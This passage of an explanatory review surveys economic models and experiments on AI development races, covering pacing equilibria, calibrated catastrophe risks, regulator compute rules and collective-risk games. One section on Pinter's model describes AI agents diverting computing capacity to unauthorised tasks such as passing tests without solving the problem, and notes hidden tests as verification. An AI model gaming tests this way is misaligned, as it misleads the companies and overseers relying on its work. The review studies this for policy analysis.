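Firms that are already far above the threshold may be unwilling to stop. Existing systems stay dangerous during a pause, so the firms would still face the hazard while they gave up growth and waited for safety to catch up. At a 15% hazard in the example, two evenly matched firms would pause if the wait were shorter than about 15 months and race if it were longer. A leader may also go somewhat above the threshold before it pauses, so even firms that end up pacing can accept some danger first.

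A firm can also race in secret. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new system stays hidden until the firm deploys it after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead, and keeps it after its rival finds out and starts racing. Their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive with the invented figures:

| Yearly hazard while racing | Longest lag at which pacing can survive |
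|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 11% | 5 months |
| 15% | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 5.9 years |
| 25% or more | Any lag |

In this example, secrecy is a serious obstacle only when pacing is barely better than racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag by reporting on systems before release. Such information doesn't help the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, because they choose their safety level only once and so can't reward a rival's restraint or respond if it rushes.

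Transparency makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. However short the lag, two firms that each expect the other to race have no reason not to race themselves.

### AI agents and market prices

Prices can also influence how AI systems behave once companies use them. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models companies that give computing capacity to AI agents, which work on their own. Each agent divides this capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The agent's objective is the company's expected profit plus a score from the unauthorised task. When agents divert more capacity to that task, they raise the probability of a shared loss that destroys part of the whole economy's output.

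If agents everywhere do less useful work, the useful work that remains becomes more valuable. Companies also want fewer workers alongside it, so wages fall, which further raises the profit from useful AI work. With the exponents in one of Pinter's examples, halving useful capacity throughout the economy makes an extra unit of it 59% more profitable at unchanged wages and 74% more profitable once wages have fallen. Agents therefore have a growing reason to return to useful work.

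Shared risk weakens this discipline. A common loss reduces profits but not the agent's score, since an agent can get credit for passing a test today whatever happens to the company later. As agents divert more, the expected loss grows and useful work counts for less in their objective, which can lead them to divert still more.

In one of Pinter's examples, the same economy can settle at a diversion rate of about 3% or 87%. A common loss destroys 99% of output, and by Pinter's formula its probability is about 14% at the lower rate and 99% at the higher one. Agents' expectations determine which outcome occurs, much as expectations determine whether Fudenberg and Koh's firms race or pace. The feedback disappears if a loss reduces the agent's score in the same proportion as profits.

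All of this holds only if the agent's objective gives some weight to the company's profit. An agent that pursued only its own score would ignore prices, and that kind of agent is the greater worry in most arguments about losing control of AI.

### Too much capacity, or too little

In Pinter's model of a one-industry economy, companies install too much AI capacity even though prices restrain the agents. When all companies expand together, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, so agents divert more of the new capacity than each owner expected. The extra diversion makes a common loss more likely, which harms everyone and makes useful work even less attractive. Each owner ignores these effects because they take wages and the probability of a loss as given.

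In a numerical example, the best capacity for society is about 14% below what the market installs. The market installs too much capacity as long as agents divert some of it and the risk feedback is not too strong. The wage effect disappears if companies hire workers before agents allocate their capacity, but the two effects of shared risk remain.

When there are two industries, one of them can have too little AI. Suppose software and consumer devices are parts of the same final product. Software agents divert 61% of their capacity from useful work, and device agents only 0.25%. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. The higher price draws software agents back to useful work. Each unit of capacity added in devices lowers total diversion by about 0.02 units, while a unit added in software raises it by 0.63.

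A small expansion in devices would therefore make people better off, while a small expansion in software would make them worse off. A charge on AI capacity raises welfare if it applies only to software and lowers welfare if it applies only to devices. A charge on both raises welfare because the gain from software is larger than the loss from devices.

Pinter tried 27 versions of this example with different weights on the agents' scores. Expanding AI in devices raised welfare in 25 of them, but total diversion fell in only 14. In the other 11 cases where welfare rose, the gain in useful production outweighed the extra risk. About 94% of the benefit in the main example comes from the price effect, so the benefit is mostly higher production, with a small safety gain. The benefit disappears if customers can easily replace one good with the other.

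### Verification spending

In another version of the model, owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn credit without doing the work. A company that verifies more gets more useful work from its agents at the current wage. But if all companies verify more, production expands and wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, which partly undoes the improvement and leaves each owner with a smaller return than it expected.

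Without shared risk, owners would therefore spend slightly too much on verification rather than too little. Shared risk has the opposite effect, because better verification by one company also protects the others from a common loss. Either effect can be larger, so the model doesn't establish that more verification alone would help.

Moving some money from AI capacity to verification raises welfare because the agents divert less, and their extra useful work makes up for the smaller capacity. So in this model, companies always spend too small a share of their AI budget on control, even when the amount is large enough.

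Pinter also asked four AI models for plausible parameter values and collected twelve sets of answers. The central answers imply that agents divert 1% to 7% of capacity, with a yearly probability of a common loss between 0.1% and 1.3%. At these values, shared risk adds very little to diversion, and only one outcome is possible. But two of the more adverse scenarios imply loss probabilities of 68% and 83%. These figures are AI models' guesses about AI systems, so they help make the assumptions concrete but don't show that real markets keep diversion low.

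### Competition among business customers

Competition can raise safety spending when accidents hurt the company responsible. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers one AI provider that serves several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. Both the provider and the businesses can pay for extra safety training.

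A firm that has fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so it gains more than the industry as a whole does. With five firms whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical, a cut in one firm's costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that firm as to all five together. Firms therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

The provider may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit through its fees. It invests more when it has more customers, since the same training helps all of them. But if it charges by use, it invests less when its customers' products become more alike. A usage fee raises each customer's costs, so the customer loses sales to rivals, which limits what the provider can charge.

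Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The harms in the model are business costs, such as damage to a company's reputation after its chatbot gives bad advice, and a careful company keeps the savings from avoiding them. But a company that avoids causing extinction gains no customers if a rival then causes it. The result therefore gives good reason to expect companies to fix visible faults, but little reason to expect them to prevent a disaster that would kill everyone.

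### What self-restraint requires

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers avoid a dangerous race by themselves only if each firm's expected loss from a disaster outweighs its profit from going faster. In a more general version, where firms can earn different profits, the two firms can pace themselves permanently only if each would always do better that way than if both raced. A single firm that expects unusually large profits from progress, or thinks the danger is small, can therefore make restraint impossible.

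Their model has only two firms. If the hazard depended on the fastest of many developers, every developer near the frontier would have to wait, along with any newcomer that could catch up in the meantime. Each would have to notice a rival's acceleration early enough to respond before the rival's lead became decisive. Safety would also have to improve during the wait, and firms already far beyond the threshold might not find waiting worthwhile.

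Even if all these conditions hold, each firm must still expect the others to show restraint. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies supported him. Such statements could help in the middle range of danger, where racing and pacing are both equilibria. They would not help where the danger is too low for firms to want restraint but still far too high for the public.

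## Calibrated estimates of the gap between racing and coordination

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. In his scenario, three racing developers finish a dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common speed limit that maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 6%. The gap is this large because he assumes great danger, productive safety research and a fast race. He also holds safety spending fixed. In a companion paper where a regulator also chooses safety spending, one year of delay can make development safer than four years of delay does in this scenario.

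### Computing power, capability and danger

The scenario runs from an AI that can do all the engineering work in machine learning to one that outperforms the best human experts in every field. At full speed, each developer devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over the period, and its monthly growth is

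φ(F) × √(xK),

where K is the developer's total computing power and x is the share that goes to capability research. Quadrupling the computing power for research therefore only doubles the pace. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold over the period, because better AI speeds up AI research. K doubles every six months whatever the developers do.

A developer at full speed is halfway after about 15 months and finishes after 18. With a constant research share x, it finishes in month T, where

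2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50%/x).

Cutting x from 50% to 25% delays the finish by only 4.1 months, because the slower developer does its later research with more chips. With x at 0.06%, the developer finishes in month 69. By then its computing power has grown almost 3,000-fold, so 0.06% of it is more than the entire amount it started with. The slow path therefore relies on nearly six years of rapid growth in chips, almost all of which serve customers.

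State risk and transition risk each contribute half of the hazard at full speed. Safety knowledge S multiplies both by e^(−S). A year of safety research at the 5% share cuts all later hazards by about 64%. Three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months, when capability is highest and rises fastest.

### The value of a month

Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to build up but prolongs exposure to each level of capability. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, V, which is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. He gives V in percent, so a V of 1% is a reduction of 0.01.

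In his scenario, cutting research from 50% to 25% lowers the cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 1.08. The reduction of 0.31 takes 4.1 months of delay, or about 7.6% a month. For a very small slowdown from 50%, V is 8.3%, because extra knowledge removes almost 11% and longer exposure adds back 2.6%.

V gets smaller as developers slow down, because less danger is left to remove. If safety research produced no knowledge, V would be negative at every speed in this scenario, since delay would only prolong exposure. Nobody would then have a reason to slow down, with or without competition.

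### Three stopping rules

A developer's expected payoff is

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (E + Pp).

H is the average of the developers' cumulative hazards, so e^(−H) is the chance that no catastrophe happens. The discount rate r is 0.25% a month. If the developer survives, it keeps a stake E and has a chance p of winning a commercial prize P. A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys all these payoffs.

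Developers compete for the prize on arrival date, and each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ. With κ at 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5, so a developer one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning. Gan sets the prize's share of everything the N developers could receive, π = P/(P + NE), at 0.5.

Suppose first that one rule binds every developer. A month's delay lowers the cumulative hazard by V and makes all profits arrive a month later, at a cost of r. One of them still wins the prize. The coordinated industry therefore keeps slowing down until

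V = r.

Now let each developer choose its own speed, but give out the prize by lottery. A developer that delays by a month lowers the industry's hazard by only V/N, because its own systems cause one Nth of the danger. It still bears the full cost r. It stops slowing down where V/N = r, or

V = Nr.

In a race, the month's delay also reduces its chance of winning. When all are level, that chance falls by a fraction κ(N − 1)/N, and the prize makes up a fraction π of the developer's expected payoff. The total cost of a month's delay is therefore r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Setting this equal to V/N and multiplying by N gives

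V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three developers, the three rules give 0.25%, 0.75% and 8.3% a month. In the race, a developer that delays by a month loses 0.25% to discounting and 2.5% to a lower chance of winning the prize, or 2.75% in total. The developer counts only a third of the danger it removes, so it slows down only if V is at least three times this total, or about 8.3%.

The table shows where different groups stop. The 37 months in the fourth row follow from the formula for T.

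| Who chooses the speed | V at which they stop | Research share | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four racing developers | 10.6% (never reached) | 95%, the maximum | 15 | 81% |
| Three racing developers | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two racing developers | 5.0% | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three, each counting all the danger from its own research | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Three, with no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
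| Three under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

An industry in one country may not be able to delay by 51 months if foreign rivals are close behind. If the common rule can delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7%, and the chance of catastrophe is 47%. In this model, therefore, most of the benefit of coordination comes from delays much longer than a year.

The developers in Gan's model also each choose a single research share for the whole period. They cannot start slowly and speed up only if a rival does, the strategy that makes restraint stable in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If real developers can observe and respond to each other, the gap between racing and coordination may be smaller than Gan estimates.

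### Where the numbers come from

Gan takes several inputs from *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group describes its proposals for regulation there as tentative. Its worked example assumes three leading companies, an 18-month period at full speed and a 75% chance of catastrophe. It also assumes that a government cap on each company's risk would lower that chance to 40%.

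That last figure matters most because Gan uses it to work out how productive safety research is. He treats the cap as a 12-month pause at the start and asks how fast knowledge would have to grow for the pause to lower the risk from 75% to 40%. But the example does not describe such a pause, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. If safety research were a quarter less productive, three racing developers would use 95% of their computing power for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 89%, compared with 7% under a common rule.

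Gan doesn't measure the strength of the contest, κ, either. He assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, then picks the κ that makes this their best choice. The contest therefore accounts for whatever discounting and the hazard externality don't explain. At his danger level, those two factors explain a hurdle of 0.75%, but the assumed half share requires 8.3%.

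Another possible explanation for such a fast race is that developers think the danger is smaller than 75%. Every developer in the model knows the true hazard, but real developers may disagree with the AI Futures Project, or each may believe that its own systems are safer than its rivals'. The fitted model can't distinguish a developer that badly wants the prize from one that thinks the danger is smaller.

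The gap also depends heavily on the assumed danger. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the figure the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. He refits the contest so that developers still race at 50%. The coordinated industry now uses 0.72% of its computing power for research, which by his formula means finishing after about 48 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 3.8%. Coordination removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69.

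The survey medians of 5% and 10% that Jones cites are lower still. V at the racing speed is proportional to the cumulative hazard, so it falls to 0.63% at a 10% risk and 0.31% at 5%. Both are below 0.75%, so three developers would go at least as fast as Gan assumes even without a prize. At a risk below about 4%, V would be less than 0.25%, and the coordinated industry would want to go that fast too. The survey medians therefore imply a much smaller gap than the headline figures suggest, and the contest does not explain that gap.

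Another assumption is that danger ends when the AI reaches the second milestone, perhaps because an expert AI still under human control could help make its successors safe. In Gan's companion paper on computing power, the chance of catastrophe under a fixed safety rule is about 58% with this assumption and more than 99% in a case where the danger continues.

All these results come from a working paper by one author, Gan. He discloses that he used Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic, to derive the algebra and write the simulations, and that he checked the output himself. The stopping rules are simple enough to verify by hand. The percentages are less certain because they depend on one group's judgments about a period that has not happened yet.

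### How much of the gap the contest explains

The shares of the gap due to the hazard externality and to the contest depend on the order in which we remove them. If we remove the contest first, the hurdle falls from 8.3% to 0.75% and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. The contest then accounts for 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and a common rule, or 91%. If we instead start by making each developer count all the danger from its own research, the hurdle falls to 2.75% and the chance of catastrophe to 33%. Removing the contest afterwards lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6%, so in this order the contest accounts for only 27 of the 69 points, or 39%.

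The results differ because the two forces multiply each other. Because of the contest, a month's delay reduces a developer's expected payoff by 2.5%. Since the developer counts only a third of the danger it removes, this adds 7.5% to its hurdle. Removing either force also removes this interaction, so the interaction counts toward whichever force we remove first. Gan averages the results from the two orders and attributes 65% of the gap to the contest.

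In the 25% case, the racing hurdle is only about 1.7%. Removing the contest lowers it to 0.75%, while making developers account for all the danger they create lowers it to about 0.58%. The contest explains 69% of the gap when removed first and 20% when removed second, an average of 44%. So the contest explains more of the gap if AI is extremely dangerous, and the hazard externality explains slightly more if AI is moderately dangerous.

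Sharing the profits would weaken the contest. If the prize made up a quarter of the total value at stake instead of half, with κ unchanged, racing developers would cut research to 8.4% and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%. Modest profit-sharing had little effect in Tan's model, where one rival was certain to deploy its system.

### What happens if only one developer slows down

If one developer alone adopts the coordinated research share of 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Most of the benefit comes from the careful developer's own systems, which cause much less danger. By Gan's formulas, the chance would fall to about 61% even if the rivals did not slow down.

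Being careful makes the developer finish about four years after its rivals and lowers its chance of winning the prize from a third to about 1%. The next table uses his formulas to compare the developers' expected payoffs, with a developer's payoff in the three-way race set to 1.

| What the developers do | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff of each careful developer | Payoff of each fast developer |
|---|---|---|---|
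| All three race | 75% | – | 1 |
| One is careful, two race at 35% | 57% | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Two are careful, one races at 50% | 39% | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| All three are careful | 6% | 3.3 | – |

In the model, all three developers would gain greatly from a rule that bound them all. But if all three were careful, any one of them could raise its payoff by about 40% by racing, so a voluntary promise to go slowly would not hold. The voluntary safety accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't limit speed, so in the model it leaves developers' reasons to race unchanged.

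Gan also considers a rule that every developer must publish its capability findings immediately. All of them then advance together, so nobody can get ahead and there is no contest. The hazard externality also disappears. If a developer does more research, everyone reaches the next level sooner, and the total danger rises in the same proportion. The developer therefore weighs the whole industry's extra danger against its own gain from finishing earlier, which is the same comparison that determines a common rule, and stops at V = r.

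This works only if publication is complete and immediate. A delay of a few months would give the discoverer an equally long lead, and developers would have good reason to keep their best findings secret. Gan also leaves out that published findings would reach foreign rivals. The catastrophe he models is a loss of control over AI, so his calculation doesn't count the danger that criminals or hostile states would misuse the findings.

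### Requiring more safety research

In Gan's model, racing developers cannot choose how much to spend on safety. If a regulator raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%, at the expense of customers, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. It would fall further, to about 46%, if developers kept capability research at 50%, but safer development lowers the value of further delay, so they raise their research share to 75%, the most that the rule allows. With the same safety share and a common speed limit, the chance would be 4.1%.

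The model fixes the safety share because its payoff for developers includes no revenue from customers during the race. A developer free to choose would therefore have no reason to keep serving customers and would move the computing power used for them into safety. If racing developers did this and kept capability research at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would be about 29%, by Gan's formulas. Real developers need the revenue and would move far less. Still, the 75% figure reflects both the effect of racing and the assumption that developers will not increase their safety share.

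Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses the same scenario but gives a regulator control over one developer's computing power. The regulator limits how much service customers lose, measured against what they would have received in the 18 months at full speed. If customers give up 11.5% of that service, the safety share can rise from 5% to 14.8% without slowing capability research. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%.

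The same sacrifice reduces risk more when it is made early. The best rule Gan finds initially puts more than a third of all computing power into safety, then cuts this share to 5% by the time capability is halfway. Under this rule, the chance of catastrophe falls to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the less dangerous case. Safety knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later. Customers also lose less when they give up computing power early, because there is less of it and the AI that runs on it is weaker.

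The regulator could take the computing power from capability research instead. At the 14.8% safety share, this removes 25% more hazard for each unit moved, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But it also delays the improvements customers would get when development ends. If customers could use nearly all the chips freed at that point, the regulator should take the extra safety computing from customers. If they couldn't, it should cut capability research to about 41% at a constant rate, which delays the finish by about five weeks and leaves a 54.8% chance of catastrophe.

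The regulator can improve safety further if customers give up more services. If they give up 34.5% instead of 11.5%, the best rules Gan finds lower the chance of catastrophe to between 28% and 34%, depending on whether customers can use the freed chips. If they give up 69%, the chance falls to between 14.5% and 21%. As customers keep less computing power, each additional unit matters more to them, so the regulator draws a growing share of the safety budget from capability research.

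### Using a delay well

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* looks at what a regulator could achieve with a delay of at most 12 months. In the plan it calls learn-then-replay, a developer first puts all its computing power into safety for a year. Computing power quadruples in that time, so the developer can then follow its original research schedule with an eighth of the total instead of half, and it puts the rest into safety. Development finishes in month 30, and the chance of catastrophe is about 2%.

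The earlier speed limit with a maximum delay of 12 months also finishes in month 30, but leaves a 47% chance. Under that rule, safety research gets 5% of computing power and customers get 87%. The timing and the assumptions about the danger are the same in both plans, so the difference comes entirely from how developers use the delay. A speed limit alone misses most of the safety improvement that the extra time makes possible.

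Under learn-then-replay, customers get no service for 30 months and, over five years, lose 13% of the value they would have received at full speed. A milder version spends 7.5 months on safety alone, then gives 40% of computing power to safety and 39% to customers. This reduces the five-year loss to 4.1%, though customers still lose about half the value of the first two years. The chance of catastrophe is 8%.

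These results depend on safety research being about as productive as Gan assumes. He also requires the monthly hazard never to exceed 4.9%, which is about 1.6% for each of three companies. If productivity is below 57% of his estimate, no plan can meet this limit with only a year's delay. Learn-then-replay is certain to meet it only if productivity is at least 69% of his estimate. At 69%, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Between 57% and 69%, he doesn't know whether a suitable plan exists.

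If safety research does nothing, a rule that reserves 25% of computing power for safety and leaves 7.7% for capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Pausing early is less risky than pausing late, since the first systems carry little danger. A pause at the start reduces danger the most in the main scenario, while one after month 16 increases it overall. If later systems made safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge became useless, the best time to pause would be around month 9.

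Neither companion paper addresses whether competing developers would follow these plans. A developer that stopped serving customers for 30 months would lose its revenue, and one that started a year late would fall behind its competitors. The regulator would also have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which is difficult because some work serves both purposes.

### A planner's stopping rule

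Gan doesn't model a planner who counts the people who would die in a catastrophe. The rule derived here extends his model and isn't a result from his papers.

Let L be the value of the lives people would have without AI's gains. Let B be the value of those gains, discounted from the date they arrive. People enjoy both if there is no catastrophe and lose both if there is one, so expected welfare is

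e^(−H) × (L + B).

A month's delay raises the chance of survival by a fraction V, which is worth V(L + B). The gains from AI arrive a month later, which costs rB. Delay doesn't reduce L, because people already have it. The planner therefore keeps slowing down until

V = rB/(L + B).

If L were zero, this would be the coordinated industry's rule, V = r. When L is positive, the planner's hurdle is lower, because a catastrophe would destroy more than the gains from AI, while delay only postpones those gains. The rule also leaves out the value of the time people live before a catastrophe, which would give the planner another reason to delay.

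The fraction B/(L + B) is the largest chance of extinction that a planner would accept in a single gamble on AI, as in Jones's model. When AI brings only faster growth and γ is 2, that cutoff is about 5%. At Gan's discount rate, the planner would then keep slowing down until V was about 0.01% a month, compared with 0.25% for the industry.

Deaths during the delay push the other way. Suppose the planner counts only people who are alive now, and a fraction m of them die each month without AI. Those people miss the gains altogether, so the cost of a month's delay rises to (r + m)B and the rule becomes

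V = (r + m)B/(L + B).

If people have 40 years of life left on average, m is about 0.21% a month. The planner's hurdle is then higher than the industry's only if AI's gains make up more than about 55% of L + B. Longer lives alone would not be enough. If AI lowers the monthly death rate from m to m₁ and changes nothing else, the formula reduces to V = m − m₁, whatever the discount rate. Even in Bostrom's case of a 1,400-year life expectancy, V is about 0.20%.

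The planner's hurdle cannot exceed r + m, about 0.46%, however valuable AI is. On Gan's curve, a planner at that limit would accept a chance of catastrophe between 6% and 12%, while racing developers accept 75%. In the 25% case, the racing hurdle of 1.7% is still nearly four times the planner's maximum. But if the risk at full speed is below about 7%, the most impatient planner would go at least as fast as the racing developers in Gan's scenario.

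In the main scenario, a much more patient planner would be only slightly safer than the coordinated industry. Even if developers never advanced beyond the first milestone, their existing systems would carry a total risk of about 2.7% while safety knowledge built up. The industry's common rule lowers the risk to 6%, which closes about 95% of the gap in risk between racing and the most cautious possible planner.

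That differs sharply from the earlier example of safety spending, in which the planner spent more than ten times as much as the coordinated industry. Gan's industry loses unusually little by delaying. It keeps all its customers when it slows down and discounts its profits at only 3% a year, so even a small reduction in danger is worth waiting for. If it discounted profits at 20% a year, its hurdle would rise to about 1.7% a month, and it would accept a chance of catastrophe between 12% and 33%.

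## Experiments on shared catastrophe and AI races

The race models assume that developers calculate their best choice exactly, but real people may not. Researchers have therefore had people play small versions of the same problem for money. Groups that could announce their plans usually paid enough to prevent a shared loss if they knew how much was needed, but never if the amount was very uncertain. In a two-player technology race, people chose the unsafe option more than half the time, even when doing so could leave the winner with a high chance of losing everything.

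### Paying to prevent a shared loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put people in groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept what they had left, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the version of the game.

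Most groups missed the target. Even at a 90% risk, only about half of them reached it.

Missing the target was a clear shortfall only when the risk was 90%. If every player pays a fair share of €20, each keeps the other €20 for certain. If nobody pays, each can expect to keep €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. A planner maximising the group's expected earnings would therefore pay nothing at 10%, be indifferent at 50% and pay in full at 90%.

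At 90%, a player gains nothing by paying less than €20 if the other five pay exactly €20 each, because the fund then misses its target. Agreeing on who pays is difficult because each player would prefer to give less and let someone else make up the difference. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) repeated the 90% version and added groups whose members started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. Unequal wealth led to an unfair division of the effort. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) found that groups in a related game did better when players could share their feelings and expectations, though this had no effect on the committed free riders.

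### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Players in that game knew how much they had to pay. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players are uncertain about the amount. They put 400 students into 40 groups of ten and gave each student €11 to spend on up to 20 poker chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. Each student also had €20 that could not be spent on chips. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15, taken partly from this €20. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

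| What the players knew | Groups that ruled out the loss | Average chips bought by a group |
|---|---|---|
| 150 chips needed, loss of €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 chips needed, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Between 100 and 200 chips needed, loss of €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both uncertain | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold ended it. Only four of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold reduced the chance of a loss at all, to between 80% and 93%, and all four still lost.

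Suppose players know the threshold is 150 and each plans to buy 15 chips. A player who buys one fewer saves €1 but loses €15. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. Within that range, one more chip lowers the probability of a loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. Every chip also pays the buyer €0.05, so the buyer gets €0.20 for spending €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, so a planner would buy it.

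The game reproduces the hazard externality with ten players, each of whom counts only a tenth of the danger they remove. If a group bought all 200 chips, each player would finish with €30. Groups that knew only the range bought 77 chips on average and finished with at most about €19 per player.

Players reliably kept their promises only when they had a selfish reason to. When the threshold and the loss were both known, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% bought fewer than they had pledged. On average, they pledged about 16 chips and bought about 8.

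The same reasoning gives the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation should fail. If the possible thresholds cover a range of W chips, one more chip is worth €15/W to its buyer and costs €0.95 after the €0.05 return. Buying is worthwhile only if W is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges on both sides of that line, with ten groups of ten students for each:

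| Possible thresholds | Width of the range | Groups that ruled out the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 |

At a width of 10, the six groups that didn't rule out the loss still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. At 20, every group failed. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly and appear to come from the same groups, so this study extends the earlier experiment rather than independently replicating it.

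In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two AI firms can pace themselves because both know what level of capability is still safe. Nobody knows that level for real AI systems. If developers behave like the students, they will hold back much less when they don't know exactly where the danger begins, even if they all agree that it is real. But the students bought their chips only once, so they could not punish anyone who broke a promise. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can speed up when a rival does, which gives each firm an extra reason to hold back.

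### A race with private risk

Collective-risk games include the hazard externality but leave out the contest incentive, because they have no prize for getting ahead of others. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) did the reverse in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired people online and asked them to play rival companies in a technological race.

In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each for the round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average was nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units,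 worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. If the players tied, both faced this risk. The loser faced no such risk, and one player's unsafe choices never endangered the other's money.

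The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338. The table gives their unsafe choices from the second round on, and what each player in a pair could expect to earn by following a fixed policy.

| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices | Earnings if both are always Safe | Earnings if both are always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 59 | 27 |
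| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 59 | 7 |

At a 10% maximum risk, a pair would earn slightly more by always choosing Unsafe, so the 64% is not evidence of too little safety. At 60% and 90%, a pair would maximise its joint earnings by always choosing Safe, but players chose Unsafe more than half the time.

The contest tempts players to choose Unsafe. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses Safe. A rival who chooses Unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize instead of half. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one unsafe choice in nine brings only a 10% chance of losing everything, so the rival's expected earnings rise from 59 to about 99.

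Every participant had a rival, however, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour was due to competition. Some players may have chosen Unsafe because it paid more in each round, or because they misunderstood the risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting the data, that people would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%. They found practically no difference, and no link between unsafe choices and how much risk people accepted in a separate gamble before the race. They added the 10% version later, and its players chose Unsafe somewhat more often. But 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. Once the analysis adjusts for nationality and other personal characteristics, the difference is too small to rule out chance.

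Neither kind of game combines the two forces, which multiply each other in Gan's model. An experiment could combine them by letting either player's unsafe choices wipe out both players' earnings. It would still not measure how far real developers fall short of a planner's choice. We can calculate the optimum in these games because the experimenters chose the payoffs and told players the probabilities. The stakes were also small, since nobody could lose more than €60.

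### Falling behind and copying a rival

Fernández Domingos and Han based the finding in the paper's title on an exploratory analysis, after finding nothing in their planned tests. Such analyses are more likely to turn up a pattern by chance.

They report that players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, perhaps because they wanted to catch up. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely significant at the usual threshold, and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out players' first choices. The pattern also reverses among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, with those who were ahead slightly more likely to choose it again.

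Unsafe choices also put a player ahead, so cause and effect are hard to separate. The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

The effect of the rival's last move is much clearer. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had just done so. Part of this difference could reflect the earlier history of the race, but the difference appears in every version of the main analysis. It also fits Fudenberg and Koh's theory, in which a firm's restraint depends on what it expects its rival to do.

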